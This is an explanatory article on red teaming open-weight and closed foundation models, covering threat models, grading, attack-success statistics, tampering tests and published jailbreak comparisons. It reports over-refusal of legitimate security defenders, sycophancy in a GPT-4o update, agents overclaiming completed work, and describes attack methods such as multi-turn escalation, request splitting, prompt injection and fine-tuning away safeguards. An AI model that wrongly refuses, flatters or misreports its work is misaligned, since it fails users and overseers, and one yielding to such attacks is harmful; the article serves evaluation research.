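# Red teaming of open-weight and proprietary foundation models

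## How a foundation model is red teamed

A foundation model is a large AI model that a developer trains on broad data and others adapt to many uses, such as answering questions and writing software. Red teaming is structured testing in which people or programs act as adversaries and try to make the model do what it should not. The practice comes from cybersecurity, where a team plays the attacker to find a system's weaknesses, as Andrew Eichen wrote for IAPP, an association of privacy professionals. Developers of language models adopted it voluntarily, and since 2023 lawmakers have begun to define it and ask for it.

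Training adjusts a very large set of numbers, called weights, that determine how the model turns an input into an output. In the glossary of the *International AI Safety Report*, Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) call a model open-weight when the public can download its weights. Open source is a stricter term that also covers components such as source code, training data and documentation, under terms that let anyone use, study, modify and share the model for any purpose. People still disagree about which of these components a developer must publish and whether a licence may forbid certain uses, so open-weight is the safer description for many models that the press calls open source. The developer of a closed model keeps the weights private, and users can reach the model only through a service that the developer or a licensed host runs.

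Safeguards are measures against misuse. A developer can train a model to refuse certain requests, which puts the safeguard in the weights, or add safeguards around the model, such as message filters or monitoring for suspicious accounts. An input that gets past these measures is a jailbreak. *OpenAI's Approach to External Red Teaming for AI Models and Systems* (Ahmad, Agarwal and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes a "model" from a "system", which is one or more models together with the software and interfaces around them. Testing a system reveals little about the model alone, and much confusion about red-team results comes from conflating the two.

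People also mistake other kinds of testing, such as benchmarking, for red teaming. A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks that every model receives in the same form, so that their scores can be compared. *Introducing DualChem* (Sehwag, 2026) describes a benchmark that Scale AI, a company that tests models for their developers, built with a US government standards centre to see how models handle chemistry questions with both legitimate and harmful uses. It consists of 600 questions, and Scale AI has run roughly 30 models on it, according to FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership*. A red teamer instead rewrites a question after the model declines it, and keeps trying until the model complies or time runs out.

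A capability evaluation measures what a model can do, whether or not it would normally agree to do it. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) runs automated question sets for this purpose, which it regards as broad but shallow, and uses the results to direct its red teaming. UK AISI's *AI Safety Institute approach to evaluations* describes red teaming as domain experts spending time with a model to probe its capabilities and try to break its safeguards, so capability evaluation and red teaming overlap in practice. An audit differs from both because it requires a standard or policy. The auditor checks whether an organisation or system complies with it, and may use a red team's findings as evidence.

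### One exercise from start to finish

*How to Red Team an AI Model for Cyber Misuse* (Oathout, Rodriguez and Masciangioli, November 2026) is an account by Scale AI staff of how they test models. The company sells this testing as a service, so the account is good evidence of how a commercial exercise runs but weaker evidence that the method works. Cybersecurity is a hard test case because defenders and attackers need the same tools. For example, a port scanner finds open ports on a network, which a security team can close or an attacker can use to break in.

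Red teaming begins with a threat model, which states who might attack, what they want and what means they have. Ahmad and colleagues suggest starting each area of testing with a question about who or what poses a risk, and to whom. Scale AI turns its answers into a taxonomy of eight attacker capabilities, from reconnaissance to data theft, and 20 tactics for getting a model to cooperate. Pairing each capability with each tactic gives 160 combinations. Spread evenly, the company's 1,849 written prompts would put between 11 and 12 on each combination, so even a large test set covers each one thinly. A taxonomy also draws attention away from whatever it omits, so OpenAI often gives its outside testers open-ended instructions when looking for new risks. Testers of GPT-4o's speech features, for example, found that the model would sometimes imitate the user's voice unprompted.

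Next, the testers and the developer have to agree on what counts as a violation before anyone attacks. Otherwise, Oathout and colleagues point out, two reviewers can read the same conversation and disagree about whether it shows a problem. In February 2025, UK AISI proposed a five-step process for testing safeguards that begins with this same step, in which developers state what their safeguards are supposed to achieve. Research papers have often skipped it. In *Comparison requires valid measurement*, Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) re-examined a published set of 160 "harmful" prompts and found that it included a request for tips on using adult dating apps. They judged that answering would clearly break OpenAI's policy for one of the ten prompts on political activities, while seven were borderline and two were plainly harmless. The fact that a model answers most of those ten is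 therefore very little evidence about its safety.

The next step is to decide what access testers will have. Ahmad and colleagues distinguish four stages at which outsiders can test a model: before release with no safeguards, before release with some safeguards (such as trained refusals), before release with safeguards in both the model and the system, and after release, as ordinary users. Early access helps a developer see the underlying capability, but an unfinished model is awkward to use, and testing it may not reveal its full capabilities. Only the released service has every safeguard in place, including account monitoring, but by then the public can use it too. The form of access also matters. Scale AI recommends testing a model as a coding agent that writes and runs code, since attackers use it that way, and then having cyber experts judge whether what the agent built is dangerous.

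People, programs or both carry out the attacks. A human expert writes a request, reads the answer and tries again with a different approach. In *Dark and Bright Side of Participatory Red-Teaming with Targets of Stereotyping* (2026), 20 participants spent up to 45 minutes each attacking a model and completed 82 attacks in total. An average attack took 6.7 exchanges, and the longest took 26. The participants rated the effort as high. An automated attacker, usually another language model, produces thousands of attempts, and a classifier grades the answers. In many teams, people find a weakness and a program then generates variations on it.

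The most distinctive part of Scale AI's method is that graders score the request and the response separately. The request score, which the company calls request posture, records how harmful the request is. Graders set it before they see the answer, because a harmless answer makes a prompt look innocent in hindsight and a dangerous one makes it look malicious. The response score, capability uplift, records how much closer the answer brought the user to causing harm. Graders estimate it by listing what the user would still have to supply. For example, a user who has received an explanation of an attack must still write the code and find a victim, while a user who has received working code only has to find a victim.

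Together, the two scores determine the severity of a finding, which the company grades as critical, high or medium. The more harmful the request, the less help it takes for the model to fail. Providing working attack code in reply to a defensive question is a failure, and merely describing a method is a failure if the request names a victim. Graders score the conversation as a whole because attackers split a job into pieces that each look harmless. Graders also disregard cover stories, such as a claim to be a penetration tester (someone an organisation has authorised to attack its systems).

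An attacker can still lower a finding's severity score by not naming a target, because a working scanner counts as a medium finding if the user asked to check their own code and as a critical one if the user named a target. *Same Request, Different Outcome*, from the security company Irregular, proposes judging a request by its technical content instead of its stated intent, partly because rules that rely on intent are brittle once attackers disguise or divide their requests. This would stop attackers from lowering the score by hiding the target, but it would also give graders less basis for distinguishing the two scanner requests, and most people who ask for a scanner are not criminals.

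Scale AI also counts a wrongful refusal as a failure, because a model that refused everything would pass any test that counts only harmful answers. *Defensive Refusal Bias* (Campbell, Kale and colleagues, 2026) examines how safety-trained models tend to turn away legitimate defenders. In figures from Scale Labs, the company's research arm, models refused outright in 12.2% of defensive conversations. The share was 43.8% for system hardening, which means closing weaknesses before anyone exploits them, and zero for log analysis. Vocabulary explained much of the difference. Refusal was 2.72 times as likely when a defensive prompt contained words like "exploit" or "payload", even where users had said that they were defenders. To catch wrongful refusals during an exercise, Scale AI's testers write four versions of a prompt on one topic and check that the model becomes more cautious as the risk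 rises.

The testers then write up what they found. OpenAI asks its outside red teamers for the prompts and responses, the category of each finding, a risk level and the reasons for it. Anyone who reads a full record of a working jailbreak could repeat it, so the developer has to control who sees the record.

Developers may repair a flaw by training the model further, improving a filter or changing a policy. Before OpenAI released its image generator DALL-E 2, red teamers got sexually explicit pictures past its defences by describing them in visual synonyms, and the company strengthened those defences before launch. A repair can also block the attacks that red teamers found without fixing the underlying weakness. Help Net Security's *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection* (2026) describes an experiment on prompt injection, an attack in which someone hides instructions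 in an email or web page that an AI agent will read. Researchers ran two automated attack tools against the same small model across 560 tasks. PISmith succeeded on 68.75% of the tasks and collected 7,132 working attacks, while RL-Hammer succeeded on 33.39% and collected 4,282. The researchers then retrained the model separately on each collection and tested both versions with attack methods that were not used in the retraining. The most effective of these methods succeeded on 19 of 40 tasks against the version trained on PISmith's larger collection, and on 11 against the other version.

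The larger collection gave the worse defence in three of the researchers' four set-ups, although they used only forty tasks and had picked ones they knew to be weak spots. They explain the worse results at least partly by the fact that attack tools tend to reuse a successful trick in new wording, so thousands of successes may amount to a few distinct attacks.

A retest therefore needs new attacks as well as the old ones. For DALL-E 3, OpenAI had GPT-4 generate many more prompts like the ones red teamers had written, then used a classifier to check whether the repaired system refused or safely rewrote each request. A prompt set like this works much like a benchmark and takes little effort to run on every later version. The retest should also cover ordinary tasks. The same researchers hardened an agent with their own training method, PIPETTE, and found that it completed 64.95% of its normal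 tasks, compared with 61.86% before.

### Attack success rate

Most red teaming exercises that quantify their results report an attack success rate. *Prompt Optimization and Evaluation for LLM Automated Red Teaming* (2025) describes it as the field's primary metric and notes that studies define it differently. It can mean the share of individual attempts that end in a violation, or the share of test cases in which at least one of several attempts does. Under the second definition, the result depends largely on the number of attempts.

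If each attempt succeeds independently with probability *p*, all *K* attempts fail with probability (1 − *p*)^*K*, and at least one succeeds with probability 1 − (1 − *p*)^*K*. When 2% of attempts succeed, the chance of at least one success is about 18% over 10 attempts, 64% over 50, and 98% over 200. A tester could truthfully publish any of these figures for the same model, so an attack success rate is close to meaningless without the number of attempts.

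Published comparisons have made this mistake. Chouldechova and colleagues examine a study that reported 89% success for its own jailbreak method and 31% for an established rival. The study counted its own method as successful if a scoring program found one successful answer among 392, while the rival got a single answer per prompt. Even a prompt that works 1% of the time has a 98% chance of succeeding at least once in 392 independent attempts. Chouldechova and colleagues also tested Llama 2 7B Chat, an older open-weight model from Meta, without any jailbreak. They gave it each of a set of harmful prompts 50 times, with the randomness of its answers increased, and at least one answer counted as a violation for 83% of the prompts. The best of 17 jailbreak methods in an earlier study had scored 88% on the same model. The two studies used different judges, so the figures are not strictly comparable,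 but repeated attempts alone evidently account for much of the success attributed to jailbreak methods.

A model can look robust because it resists most attacks, yet still be vulnerable. Raconteur's *Inside the UK's AI Security Institute* reports that AISI's tests of 22 models produced more than 62,000 harmful behaviours in 1.8 million attempts. That is roughly 3.4 per hundred attempts, but every model proved vulnerable.

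The formula can mislead when a tester applies it to an average success rate. An average of 2% might mean that each of a hundred harmful requests works 2% of the time, in which case 50 attempts at each will unlock about 64 of them. It might also mean that two requests always work and the other 98 never do, in which case 50 attempts at each will unlock only two. With a 2% average, 50 independent attempts at each request can be expected to unlock at most about 64% of the requests. The true figure depends on how much the success rate varies between requests, so a careful report gives results for each one.

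The measured success rate also depends on how attacks are scored. Of the 82 attacks in the participatory study, evaluators counted 52 as successes, 16 as failures and 14 as ambiguous, so the success rate is 63% or 80% depending on whether the ambiguous ones count as successes. Automated judges also make errors, and their error rates can differ between the models being tested. Chouldechova and colleagues give a hypothetical example in which two systems each fail half the time and a judge scores about 80% of each system's answers correctly. If the judge catches 90% of real violations by one system and wrongly flags 30% of its harmless answers, the measured failure rate is 60%. If the figures for the other system are 76% and 16%, its measured rate is 46%, and it looks safer only because of the judge's errors.

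### What a clean result proves

Sometimes the attackers get nowhere. Suppose that they make 300 independent attempts and none succeeds. The true rate need not be zero, since a model that fails rarely will often survive 300 attempts by luck. The usual way to express the remaining doubt is to find the highest rate at which so clean a run would still happen at least 5% of the time. Setting (1 − *p*)^300 = 0.05 gives *p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/300), or just under 1%, and statisticians call this a 95% upper bound. (Dividing three by the number of attempts gives nearly the same answer.)

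If the true success rate were at the upper bound of 1 per cent, an attacker who made another 300 attempts would have a 95 per cent chance of succeeding at least once. To lower the bound to 0.01 per cent, the testers would need about 30,000 attempts without a success.

All this also assumes that attempts are independent, and real attempts are not. Human testers learn from each failure and adjust the next attempt. Automated tools repeat themselves, as PISmith and RL-Hammer did. If the 300 clean attempts were ten tricks in 30 wordings each, and all the wordings of a trick succeed or fail together, then the testers have made only ten independent attempts, and the same calculation puts the upper bound at about 26%.

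The attempts are also not a random sample of the attacks that the model will meet. The bound applies only to the population of attacks the testers drew from. Chouldechova and colleagues want studies to specify that population in advance, as a probability distribution over harmful requests and the conditions under which the attacker works. Few studies do this. Even a well-specified population goes out of date, because outsiders keep inventing methods, and more attempts with the old methods don't show how the model will respond to new ones. UK AISI's *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems* lists new agent frameworks and new ways around safeguards among the developments that can change what users get out of a model and therefore call for retesting.

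A single confirmed violation proves that a weakness exists, regardless of sampling, and many exercises aim only to find one. A run that finds none supports a much narrower claim about particular attacks on a particular version. UK AISI has tried to make such results more useful by changing what testers estimate. In its worked example from May 2025, a hypothetical developer uses red teaming to estimate how much effort an attacker would need to get past the safeguards, then feeds that estimate into a model of how many real attackers the effort would deter. An estimate of effort is easier to use than a bare percentage, but it holds only if the testers were about as skilled and patient as the attackers they stood in for.

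## What public weights change for the tester

To stand in for attackers, red teamers need the same means of attack, and public weights give attackers more of them. An attacker can only send messages to a closed model through the developer's service, but can run a copy of an open-weight model on their own machine and alter it as well as prompt it. Much of the difference between testing the two kinds of model follows from this and can be worked out without experiments.

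### A service and a file

The red team for a closed model tests one system, which includes the model, its filters, the hidden instructions that the developer puts before each conversation and the rest of the service. The red team for an open-weight model has no single system to test, because anyone can compress the model, merge it with another, connect it to search tools or fine-tune it (train it further, usually on a comparatively small set of examples), and then publish the result. The *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Concordia AI and Z.AI, 2026) therefore advises developers to reason about a distribution of possible variants. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) reports that people have fine-tuned thousands of open-weight text models specifically to disable their safeguards.

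Public weights also change which safeguards matter. The developer of a closed model can rely on trained refusals, message filters and account monitoring together. A filter published alongside open weights is a separate program that users can choose not to run. The only safeguards in the weights themselves are the model's trained refusals and its lack of knowledge about any dangerous subject that the developer kept out of the training data. Testing an open-weight model with its filter still helps predict accidents and casual misuse, but it reveals little about what a determined attacker could do.

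The provider of a closed model can ask users to identify themselves, limit how fast they send requests and ban them. A person with a downloaded copy has no account to lose and can make as many attempts as their hardware allows, so a low success rate per attempt offers much less protection. Bengio and colleagues point out that attackers can also practise on an open-weight model and then try what they learn on a similar closed one. Searching for flaws on the closed service alone would be harder, because the provider might notice.

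After release, the developer of a closed model can see how people attack it and give that information to the next red team. *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues, 2024) lists three places where people run open models: their own computers, rented cloud machines and companies that specialise in hosting models. By default, the developer of an open model sees none of this use. A specialist host at least knows which models its customers run and could agree to monitor their use, but an attacker can run the model elsewhere.

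The last difference is repair, and it is the one that matters most for the timing of tests. In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, a closed model. Outside evaluators found that the new version flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm, and OpenAI went back to the previous version. It could not have done this with gpt-oss-120b, its open-weight model, which people download more than three million times a month from the sharing platform Hugging Face, according to Casper and colleagues. OpenAI could publish a corrected version and ask platforms to delete the old one, which would stop many casual users from finding it, but anyone who already had a copy could keep using it. If testers find a fault a month after release, the developer of a closed model can still repair it, while the developer of an open-weight model can mostly just warn the public.

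### Lower bounds and worst cases

A little notation helps to show what prompt tests can and cannot establish about a model whose weights are public. Let *h*(*x*, *w*) be the severity of the answer that a model with weights *w* gives to prompt *x*. The worst that the released model can do is the maximum over all prompts:

*W*(*w*) = max over *x* of *h*(*x*, *w*).

Testers can try only some of the possible prompts. Che, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities*, observe that there are vastly more strings of 20 tokens (the word fragments that a language model reads) than particles in the known universe. The worst answer that testers record is therefore a lower bound on the worst case, *W*(*w*), even for a closed model.

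Public weights add a second gap. An attacker with a budget *B* of money, data and skill can turn *w* into any of a set of altered weights, *A*(*w*, *B*), and then look for the worst prompt:

*W*_open(*w*, *B*) = max over *w*′ in *A*(*w*, *B*) of *W*(*w*′).

An attacker can leave the weights unchanged, so *W*_open is at least as large as *W*(*w*). More prompts may bring the testers closer to *W*(*w*), but they do not show how far *W*_open lies above it. That gap can be large because refusal training often hides a capability without removing it, and fine-tuning can bring it back.

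A tampering test is meant to measure this distance. Testers change the weights, or the internal values that the model computes as it reads a prompt, and then see what it can do. Che and colleagues tested 65 versions of a small Meta model that researchers had trained to suppress hazardous biological knowledge. On 64 of them, the better of two fine-tuning attacks recovered at least as much as the best of five prompt attacks. Fine-tuning also matched or beat a prompt attack from UK AISI, which most of the team had never seen, on 60 versions. Tampering tests therefore usually err on the high side when used to estimate what prompts could achieve, including prompts that nobody has invented yet, which makes them useful for closed models too. But the exceptions show that the estimate can be too low, and all 65 versions came from one model.

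The worst result from a tampering test is a lower bound on *W*_open because testers try only a limited number of alterations, and a prompt test is a lower bound on *W*(*w*) for the same reason. Concordia AI and Z.AI therefore go too far when they describe tampering tests as giving tighter "upper bounds" on the worst case. The search also takes a lot of computation. Casper and colleagues explain that a fine-tuning attack can vary in its learning rate (how far each step moves the weights), number of steps, training method and data. Trying every combination of five settings for each would take 625 training runs, and the testers would still not have tried merging the model with another or deleting some of its weights. Safeguards that withstand one kind of tampering can fail against another, and researchers do not yet know which attacks testers can safely leave out.

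Casper and colleagues hold that enough fine-tuning on enough data will undo any safeguard, so testers who claim that a model resists tampering need to state how much data, computing and skill the attack used, as well as the method, just as they would state the number of attempts when reporting an attack success rate.

### Marginal risk

Even a perfect measurement of the worst case would not settle whether a developer should publish the weights, because attackers may already have something as good. Marginal risk is the risk that a release adds to what existing models and other technologies already make possible. Kapoor and colleagues set out six steps for assessing it. The analyst identifies the threat and the people who might carry it out, establishes how much of this harm happens without open models, describes existing defences, presents evidence of what open models add, estimates how easily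 defenders could respond, and states the assumptions and uncertainties. Kapoor and colleagues checked seven earlier studies of misuse against these steps and found six incomplete. They concluded that those studies could not by themselves show an increase in risk, but not that the studies were wrong.

In February 2024, Kapoor and colleagues applied the method to two cases and reached opposite conclusions. They judged the added risk from automated tools that find software vulnerabilities to be low, because attackers already had such tools and defenders could use the new models too. They judged the added risk from sexual images of real people made without their consent to be considerable, because fine-tuned open models let people with no expertise make pictures of a particular person, and nobody had a good defence. Nobody can recall the weights in either case, so irreversibility alone cannot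 determine how much risk a release adds. In the vulnerability case, they assumed that defenders would keep their better access to the best tools, so anyone relying on that judgement now would need to check it against current models.

To measure marginal risk, a red team has to set the same dangerous task with the new open-weight model, a search engine, older open-weight models and closed services, and compare the results. Much depends on how the testers treat the closed services. If a closed model has the same dangerous skill as the new open one but its service blocks most requests to use it, comparing the models' raw skill would suggest that the release adds no risk. The release may add a great deal when compared with what an attacker can get out of the closed service. Kapoor and colleagues ask analysts to examine how well the closed service's defences work, since some of them fail, before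 assuming that a closed release is safer.

The first *International AI Safety Report* (January 2025) described a high-level consensus that greater openness should be judged by its marginal risk. The second edition, by Bengio and colleagues, adds the serious reservation that small increases in risk across successive releases can add up to a large one. Suppose every developer refuses to publish a model that raises some risk by more than 5% over what existing models allow. Each published model becomes part of the baseline for the next, so 15 releases at the limit would roughly double the risk (1.05^15 ≈ 2.08) without any developer breaking the rule.

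Measuring every release against a baseline from one fixed date would show how risk builds up across releases. But it would also hold the latest developer responsible for risks that earlier releases created and that would remain if that developer published nothing. Concordia AI and Z.AI recommend periodic reviews of the cumulative trend alongside the assessment of each release.

### A lower threshold for open weights

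Many developers set capability thresholds, levels of dangerous skill at which they must add safeguards or hold back a release. Concordia AI, an AI safety social enterprise, and Z.AI, the Chinese company behind the open-weight GLM models, argue that an open-weight model should count as reaching a threshold at a lower measured capability than a closed one.

The argument uses four dimensions. The deployment environment is where the model runs and under what controls. The threat source is whoever or whatever might cause harm, including malicious users and honest mistakes. Enabling capability is what the model can do that the harm requires, and societal resilience is how well a society can withstand the harm and recover from it. A release crosses the threshold when the first three together exceed what society can absorb. Publishing the weights removes controls from the environment and adds threat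 sources. The capability that matters also becomes what a well-resourced actor could extract from the model, rather than what it does as released. If resilience stays the same, the model has to be less capable to stay below the threshold.

The two organisations distinguish four tiers of actor. Ordinary users do not change the weights and rely on published jailbreaks and ready-made tools. Skilled developers can fine-tune the model on a single machine with public software. Professional teams can retrain the whole model and build agents around it, and well-resourced actors have money, data and computing power comparable to those of the developer. The provider of a closed service can refuse access to some of these actors, but public weights are available to all of them at once. Once a professional team has removed the safeguards and published its version, ordinary users can download it without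 knowing how to modify a model.

Suppose a closed model reaches the threshold at a score of 60 on some test of dangerous skill, and fine-tuning can add 10 points. An open-weight model that scores 50 as released should then count as having reached 60. But if the developer has already fine-tuned the model and measured 60 directly, lowering the threshold to 50 as well would count the same 10 points twice. After a good tampering test, the remaining reasons for a lower threshold are the missing controls and the wider range of attackers, and nobody has shown how many points those are worth. Concordia AI and Z.AI give no figure and ask for a holistic judgement across the four dimensions. This leaves a lot of discretion to a developer such as Z.AI, which has a commercial interest in publishing weights.

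They concede that open weights can raise resilience by giving defenders access to the model, and that thresholds might rise again over time if a community of users proves good at finding threats. They also concede that a closed developer's higher threshold is justified only if its internal governance works. They leave loss of control over AI out of their list of risks because they find no substantial evidence that publishing weights makes it worse.

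Concordia AI and Z.AI would also scale testing to how a release compares with the best closed models, from a light check for a model well below them to the most intensive testing for one that exceeds them. Because this baseline moves as closed models improve, a model with the same dangerous skill would get less testing over time unless the fixed thresholds are strict enough to catch it. *Beyond the Binary* (2026) similarly proposes tiers of release based on demonstrated safety and the risks of the particular context, which would also depend on tests that can demonstrate safety.

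### What testers gain from open weights

Public weights help attackers, but they also let far more people test a model, and test it more thoroughly. Outsiders can examine an open-weight model without the developer's permission or the risk that a provider will close their account because their work looks like misuse. Kapoor and colleagues note that the safety measures around closed models have made some research difficult or impossible. They also argue that wider scrutiny of earlier digital technologies, including by the groups most exposed to harm, revealed problems that developers had missed. After the Chinese company DeepSeek published the weights of its R1 model in January 2025, independent researchers could do safety work on a model close to the frontier. Red teams can also use the same tools as real attackers, including fine-tuning, so their tests better resemble real attacks.

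Results on open weights are easier to reproduce. Michaelov, Arnett and colleagues (2026), in *How Open Must Language Models be to Enable Reliable Scientific Inference?*, describe how closed services change without notice and eventually disappear. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 scores on recognising prime numbers differed by as much as 60% between the models' March and June 2023 versions, and OpenAI has since withdrawn both of those versions of GPT-3.5. A violation on a closed service still proves that the fault existed. Comparing the safety of two closed models is much harder, since a later tester may be examining a different product under the same name, and nobody outside the company can tell whether a refusal came from the model, a filter or a hidden instruction. Downloaded weights stay the same, and a tester can run them without filters or hidden instructions.

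Public weights also let testers calculate the probability of a particular answer directly, even if it would appear only once in a million attempts. A fully closed service returns only text, so testers find a rare harmful answer only if it happens to come up. With the weights, researchers can also study the internal values that accompany a refusal and look for signs of hidden capabilities. Some of this work also needs the training data or code, which most open-weight developers do not release.

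Public weights give defenders a tool they control. A hospital or bank can run an open-weight model on its own machines without sending confidential data to another company, and can remove the wrongful refusals that Scale Labs found in defensive work. *Unconstrained CTI-REALM with Open-Weights* (2026) compares open-weight and closed models on tasks that include writing database queries and rules for detecting attacks. The best open-weight model scored 0.75 on the queries and 0.90 on the rules, against 0.78 and 0.91 for the best closed models. The gap in median scores was wider, with open-weight models at 0.57 on queries and 0.80 on rules, against 0.71 and 0.88 for closed models. A security team would therefore lose little on these tasks by using the best open-weight model, but more by using an average one.

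Publishing weights makes outside testing possible, but people with the skill and time still have to do it. If they find a fault, the developer can't repair the copies already downloaded. Some questions also don't require weights. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) argues that black-box access, meaning access to a system's outputs alone, is the minimum for an informative audit. Black-box testing is easy to repeat and shows how a system behaves in practice. To find out whether a bank's chatbot mistreats customers, testers should question the chatbot itself, because the bare weights of the model behind it would not give them the answer.

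### Where the contrast breaks down

Some closed developers sell fine-tuning as a service, training a private version of the model on a customer's examples without handing over the weights. Che and colleagues cite a 2023 experiment in which fine-tuning on just ten examples removed GPT-3.5's refusals, and in February 2026 Bengio and colleagues listed GPT-5 as open to fine-tuning. A red team that only prompts the standard version of such a model misses part of what customers can do with it. The developer can still screen the examples and withdraw the altered model, but customers may disguise harmful examples, and detecting this reliably is an unsolved problem.

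Some open-weight models, on the other hand, are too large for most people to use. *Beyond Release* (Solaiman, Bommasani and colleagues, 2025) argues that making weights available does not make them accessible. It calculates that running Meta's Llama 3.1 405B takes at least eight of Nvidia's H100 chips, which together cost about $200,000 at early 2025 prices, and that fine-tuning the whole model takes 3.25 terabytes of memory. At 80 gigabytes per chip, that comes to 41 chips and about $1 million. Renting chips costs less up front, and lighter methods of fine-tuning need much less memory. Still, cost limits the danger of one team stripping the safeguards for everybody else, because removing them does not make the model any smaller. Ordinary users would need someone to shrink the stripped model, probably with some loss of ability, or a company to host it.

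When a company hosts an open-weight model, testers use the model as a service. *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (2026), a study of AI agents that claim to have done more than they did, tested four open-weight models through hosting services. For two of them, the researchers used a single hosting company throughout each run and reported results separately for each company, because the host's settings might affect how a model behaves. A host can also add filters, keep logs and ban users. A red team's findings on a hosted model therefore apply to the model as that company serves it, and someone who downloads the weights may get different results.

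Closed weights can also become available through theft. Bengio and colleagues knew of no publicly confirmed theft as of December 2025, but they cite research suggesting that AI data centres might not withstand the most capable attackers. Closed models are, on average, more capable than open-weight ones, and a thief could remove a stolen model's safeguards and run it without the developer's filters and monitoring. To estimate the damage a theft could do, the developer of a closed model would have to run the same tampering tests as a developer who planned to release the weights.

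## Prompt attacks on open-weight and closed models compared

Most published comparisons of open-weight and closed models use only prompts and do not alter the weights. Open-weight models usually do worse in these comparisons. Publishing a model's weights does not change how it answers a prompt, so the difference must come from things that tend to accompany publication, such as the lack of filters or a developer that put less work into refusals.

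### Cisco's tests of single prompts and conversations

Cisco, which sells security products for networks and AI systems, tested open-weight and closed models in two studies six months apart. In *Death by a Thousand Prompts*, Chang, Conley and colleagues (2025) sent 1,024 prompts from a private database to each of eight open-weight models from eight developers, without following up on any answer. They then used OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo to attack the same models in conversation. In each conversation, it pursued one of 96 malicious aims with one of five strategies, such as role-play, splitting a request into harmless-looking pieces, or starting with an innocent question and escalating. Conversations averaged five to ten turns, and GPT-3.5 Turbo also judged whether the attack had achieved its aim.

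Single-prompt attacks succeeded 13% of the time on average, while attacks through conversation succeeded 64% of the time. Every model was more vulnerable in conversation. Chang and colleagues report a two- to tenfold increase, though their published rates give a range from 1.7 times for Google's Gemma 3 1B to 8.5 times for Microsoft's Phi-4. Success varied much less by strategy than by model. All five strategies succeeded between 89% and 95% of the time against Mistral Large 2, and between 20% and 33% against Gemma.

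These measurements are rough. Cisco reports 499 conversations across all the models, or about 62 each if the researchers divided them evenly. With 62 conversations, chance alone can move a rate near 50% by about 12 points in either direction. Cisco also used GPT-3.5 Turbo, an old model, as both attacker and judge, and warns that its results may include false positives and negatives. The gap between Mistral and Gemma is too large for chance to explain, but the order of the models in the middle is unreliable.

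Conley and Chang (2026), in *Proprietary Problems*, then tested 15 closed models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Amazon and xAI, using 2,006 single prompts per model and 6,986 multi-turn attacks in total. "The pattern we documented in open models holds in closed ones," they wrote, as quoted by CFO Dive. It holds for most of them, but Amazon's three models resisted multi-turn attacks better than single prompts. One of these, Nova 2 Lite, had the lowest multi-turn attack success rate in either study, at 8%. The table compares all eight open-weight models with six of the closed ones. Some of the closed models' figures come from SC Media's *Cisco study finds major frontier models susceptible to multi-turn prompt injection attacks*.

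| Model | Weights | Single prompts | Conversations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral Large 2 | Open | 22% | 93% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast, without reasoning | Closed | 34% | 88% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | Open | 17% | 87% |
| Qwen3-32B | Open | 13% | 86% |
| DeepSeek v3.1 | Open | 18% | 80% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | Closed | 18% | 73% |
| Phi-4 | Open | 6% | 54% |
| GLM-4.5-Air | Open | 7% | 48% |
| gpt-oss-20b | Open | 6% | 40% |
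| Nova Micro | Closed | 65% | 31% |
| Gemma 3 1B | Open | 15% | 26% |
| GPT-5.4 | Closed | 3% | 25% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Closed | 4% | 16% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | Closed | 2% | 11% |

Closed models had the lowest attack success rates, but the ranges of the two groups mostly overlap. In conversational attacks, Gemini 3 Pro did worse than four of the eight open-weight models, and Grok 4.1 Fast did worse than seven. The studies used different numbers of prompts and models of different ages, so their averages are not directly comparable. The closed models all faced the same test, however, and their rates span 80 percentage points.

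A model's settings can affect its attack results as much as the choice of model. When Conley and Chang switched on Grok 4.1 Fast's reasoning mode, in which the model works through a problem before it answers, the success rate of multi-turn attacks fell from 88% to 43%. Reasoning is off by default, according to Help Net Security's *Frontier AI models collapse under multi-turn AI attacks, Cisco finds* (2026). A comparison that does not state its settings could rank this model either among the worst in the table or in the middle.

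Some of the violations are also fairly mild. The closed models' single-prompt failures clustered in hate speech, profanity and specialised advice, so Nova Micro's 65% does not measure how often it would help someone build a weapon.

### Cyber and biology requests

Tests more directly related to dangerous misuse have shown wider gaps. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* reports that SaferAI, a safety nonprofit, gave offensive cyber and dual-use biology tasks to GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from Z.ai, and to Anthropic's closed Claude Opus 4.7. GLM-5.2 refused none of the tasks, while Claude refused so consistently that SaferAI could not finish the cyber benchmark.

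SaferAI was measuring capability, so it did not need to disguise its requests or argue with refusals. This makes GLM-5.2's result worse than a high jailbreak rate, because the model had no safeguard on these tasks for a jailbreak to defeat. But a capability benchmark contains no harmless requests for comparison, so it cannot show how many of Claude's refusals were mistaken. A model's readiness to answer can also be useful, as when Hugging Face used GLM-5.2 to help defend itself after OpenAI's agents broke into its systems.

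SaferAI tested GLM-5.2 through a hosted service and did not run downloaded weights. GLM-5.2 answered every task, so no filter on the service can have blocked them, and a downloaded copy would be unlikely to refuse more. If a filter had blocked some tasks and lowered the score, readers could not have told whether the weights offered any protection on their own.

Refusals matter more as a model becomes more capable. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI, 2026) judged GLM-5.2's cyber capabilities similar to those of Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic had released four months earlier. Z.ai held back the weights of the next version, GLM-5.3, for two weeks to test and strengthen its controls, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026).

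Scale AI's test is larger and better defined. In September 2026, Oathout and colleagues ran the company's 1,849 cyber prompts against six models, with one prompt per conversation. Another language model judged the answers, counting an answer as a violation if it was oriented toward offense and specific enough to act on. The leading open-weight model had the highest violation rate, at 44%. Every closed frontier model was under 16%, and the best two were under 1%.

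With this many prompts, sampling error on the 44% is only about two points. But that figure is for the worst of six models, not an average for open-weight models. The rates for closed models would probably rise if the attacker could reply. In Cisco's tests, the rate for GPT-5.4 rose from 3% on single prompts to 25% in conversation, so "under 1%" applies to an attacker who sends only one message.

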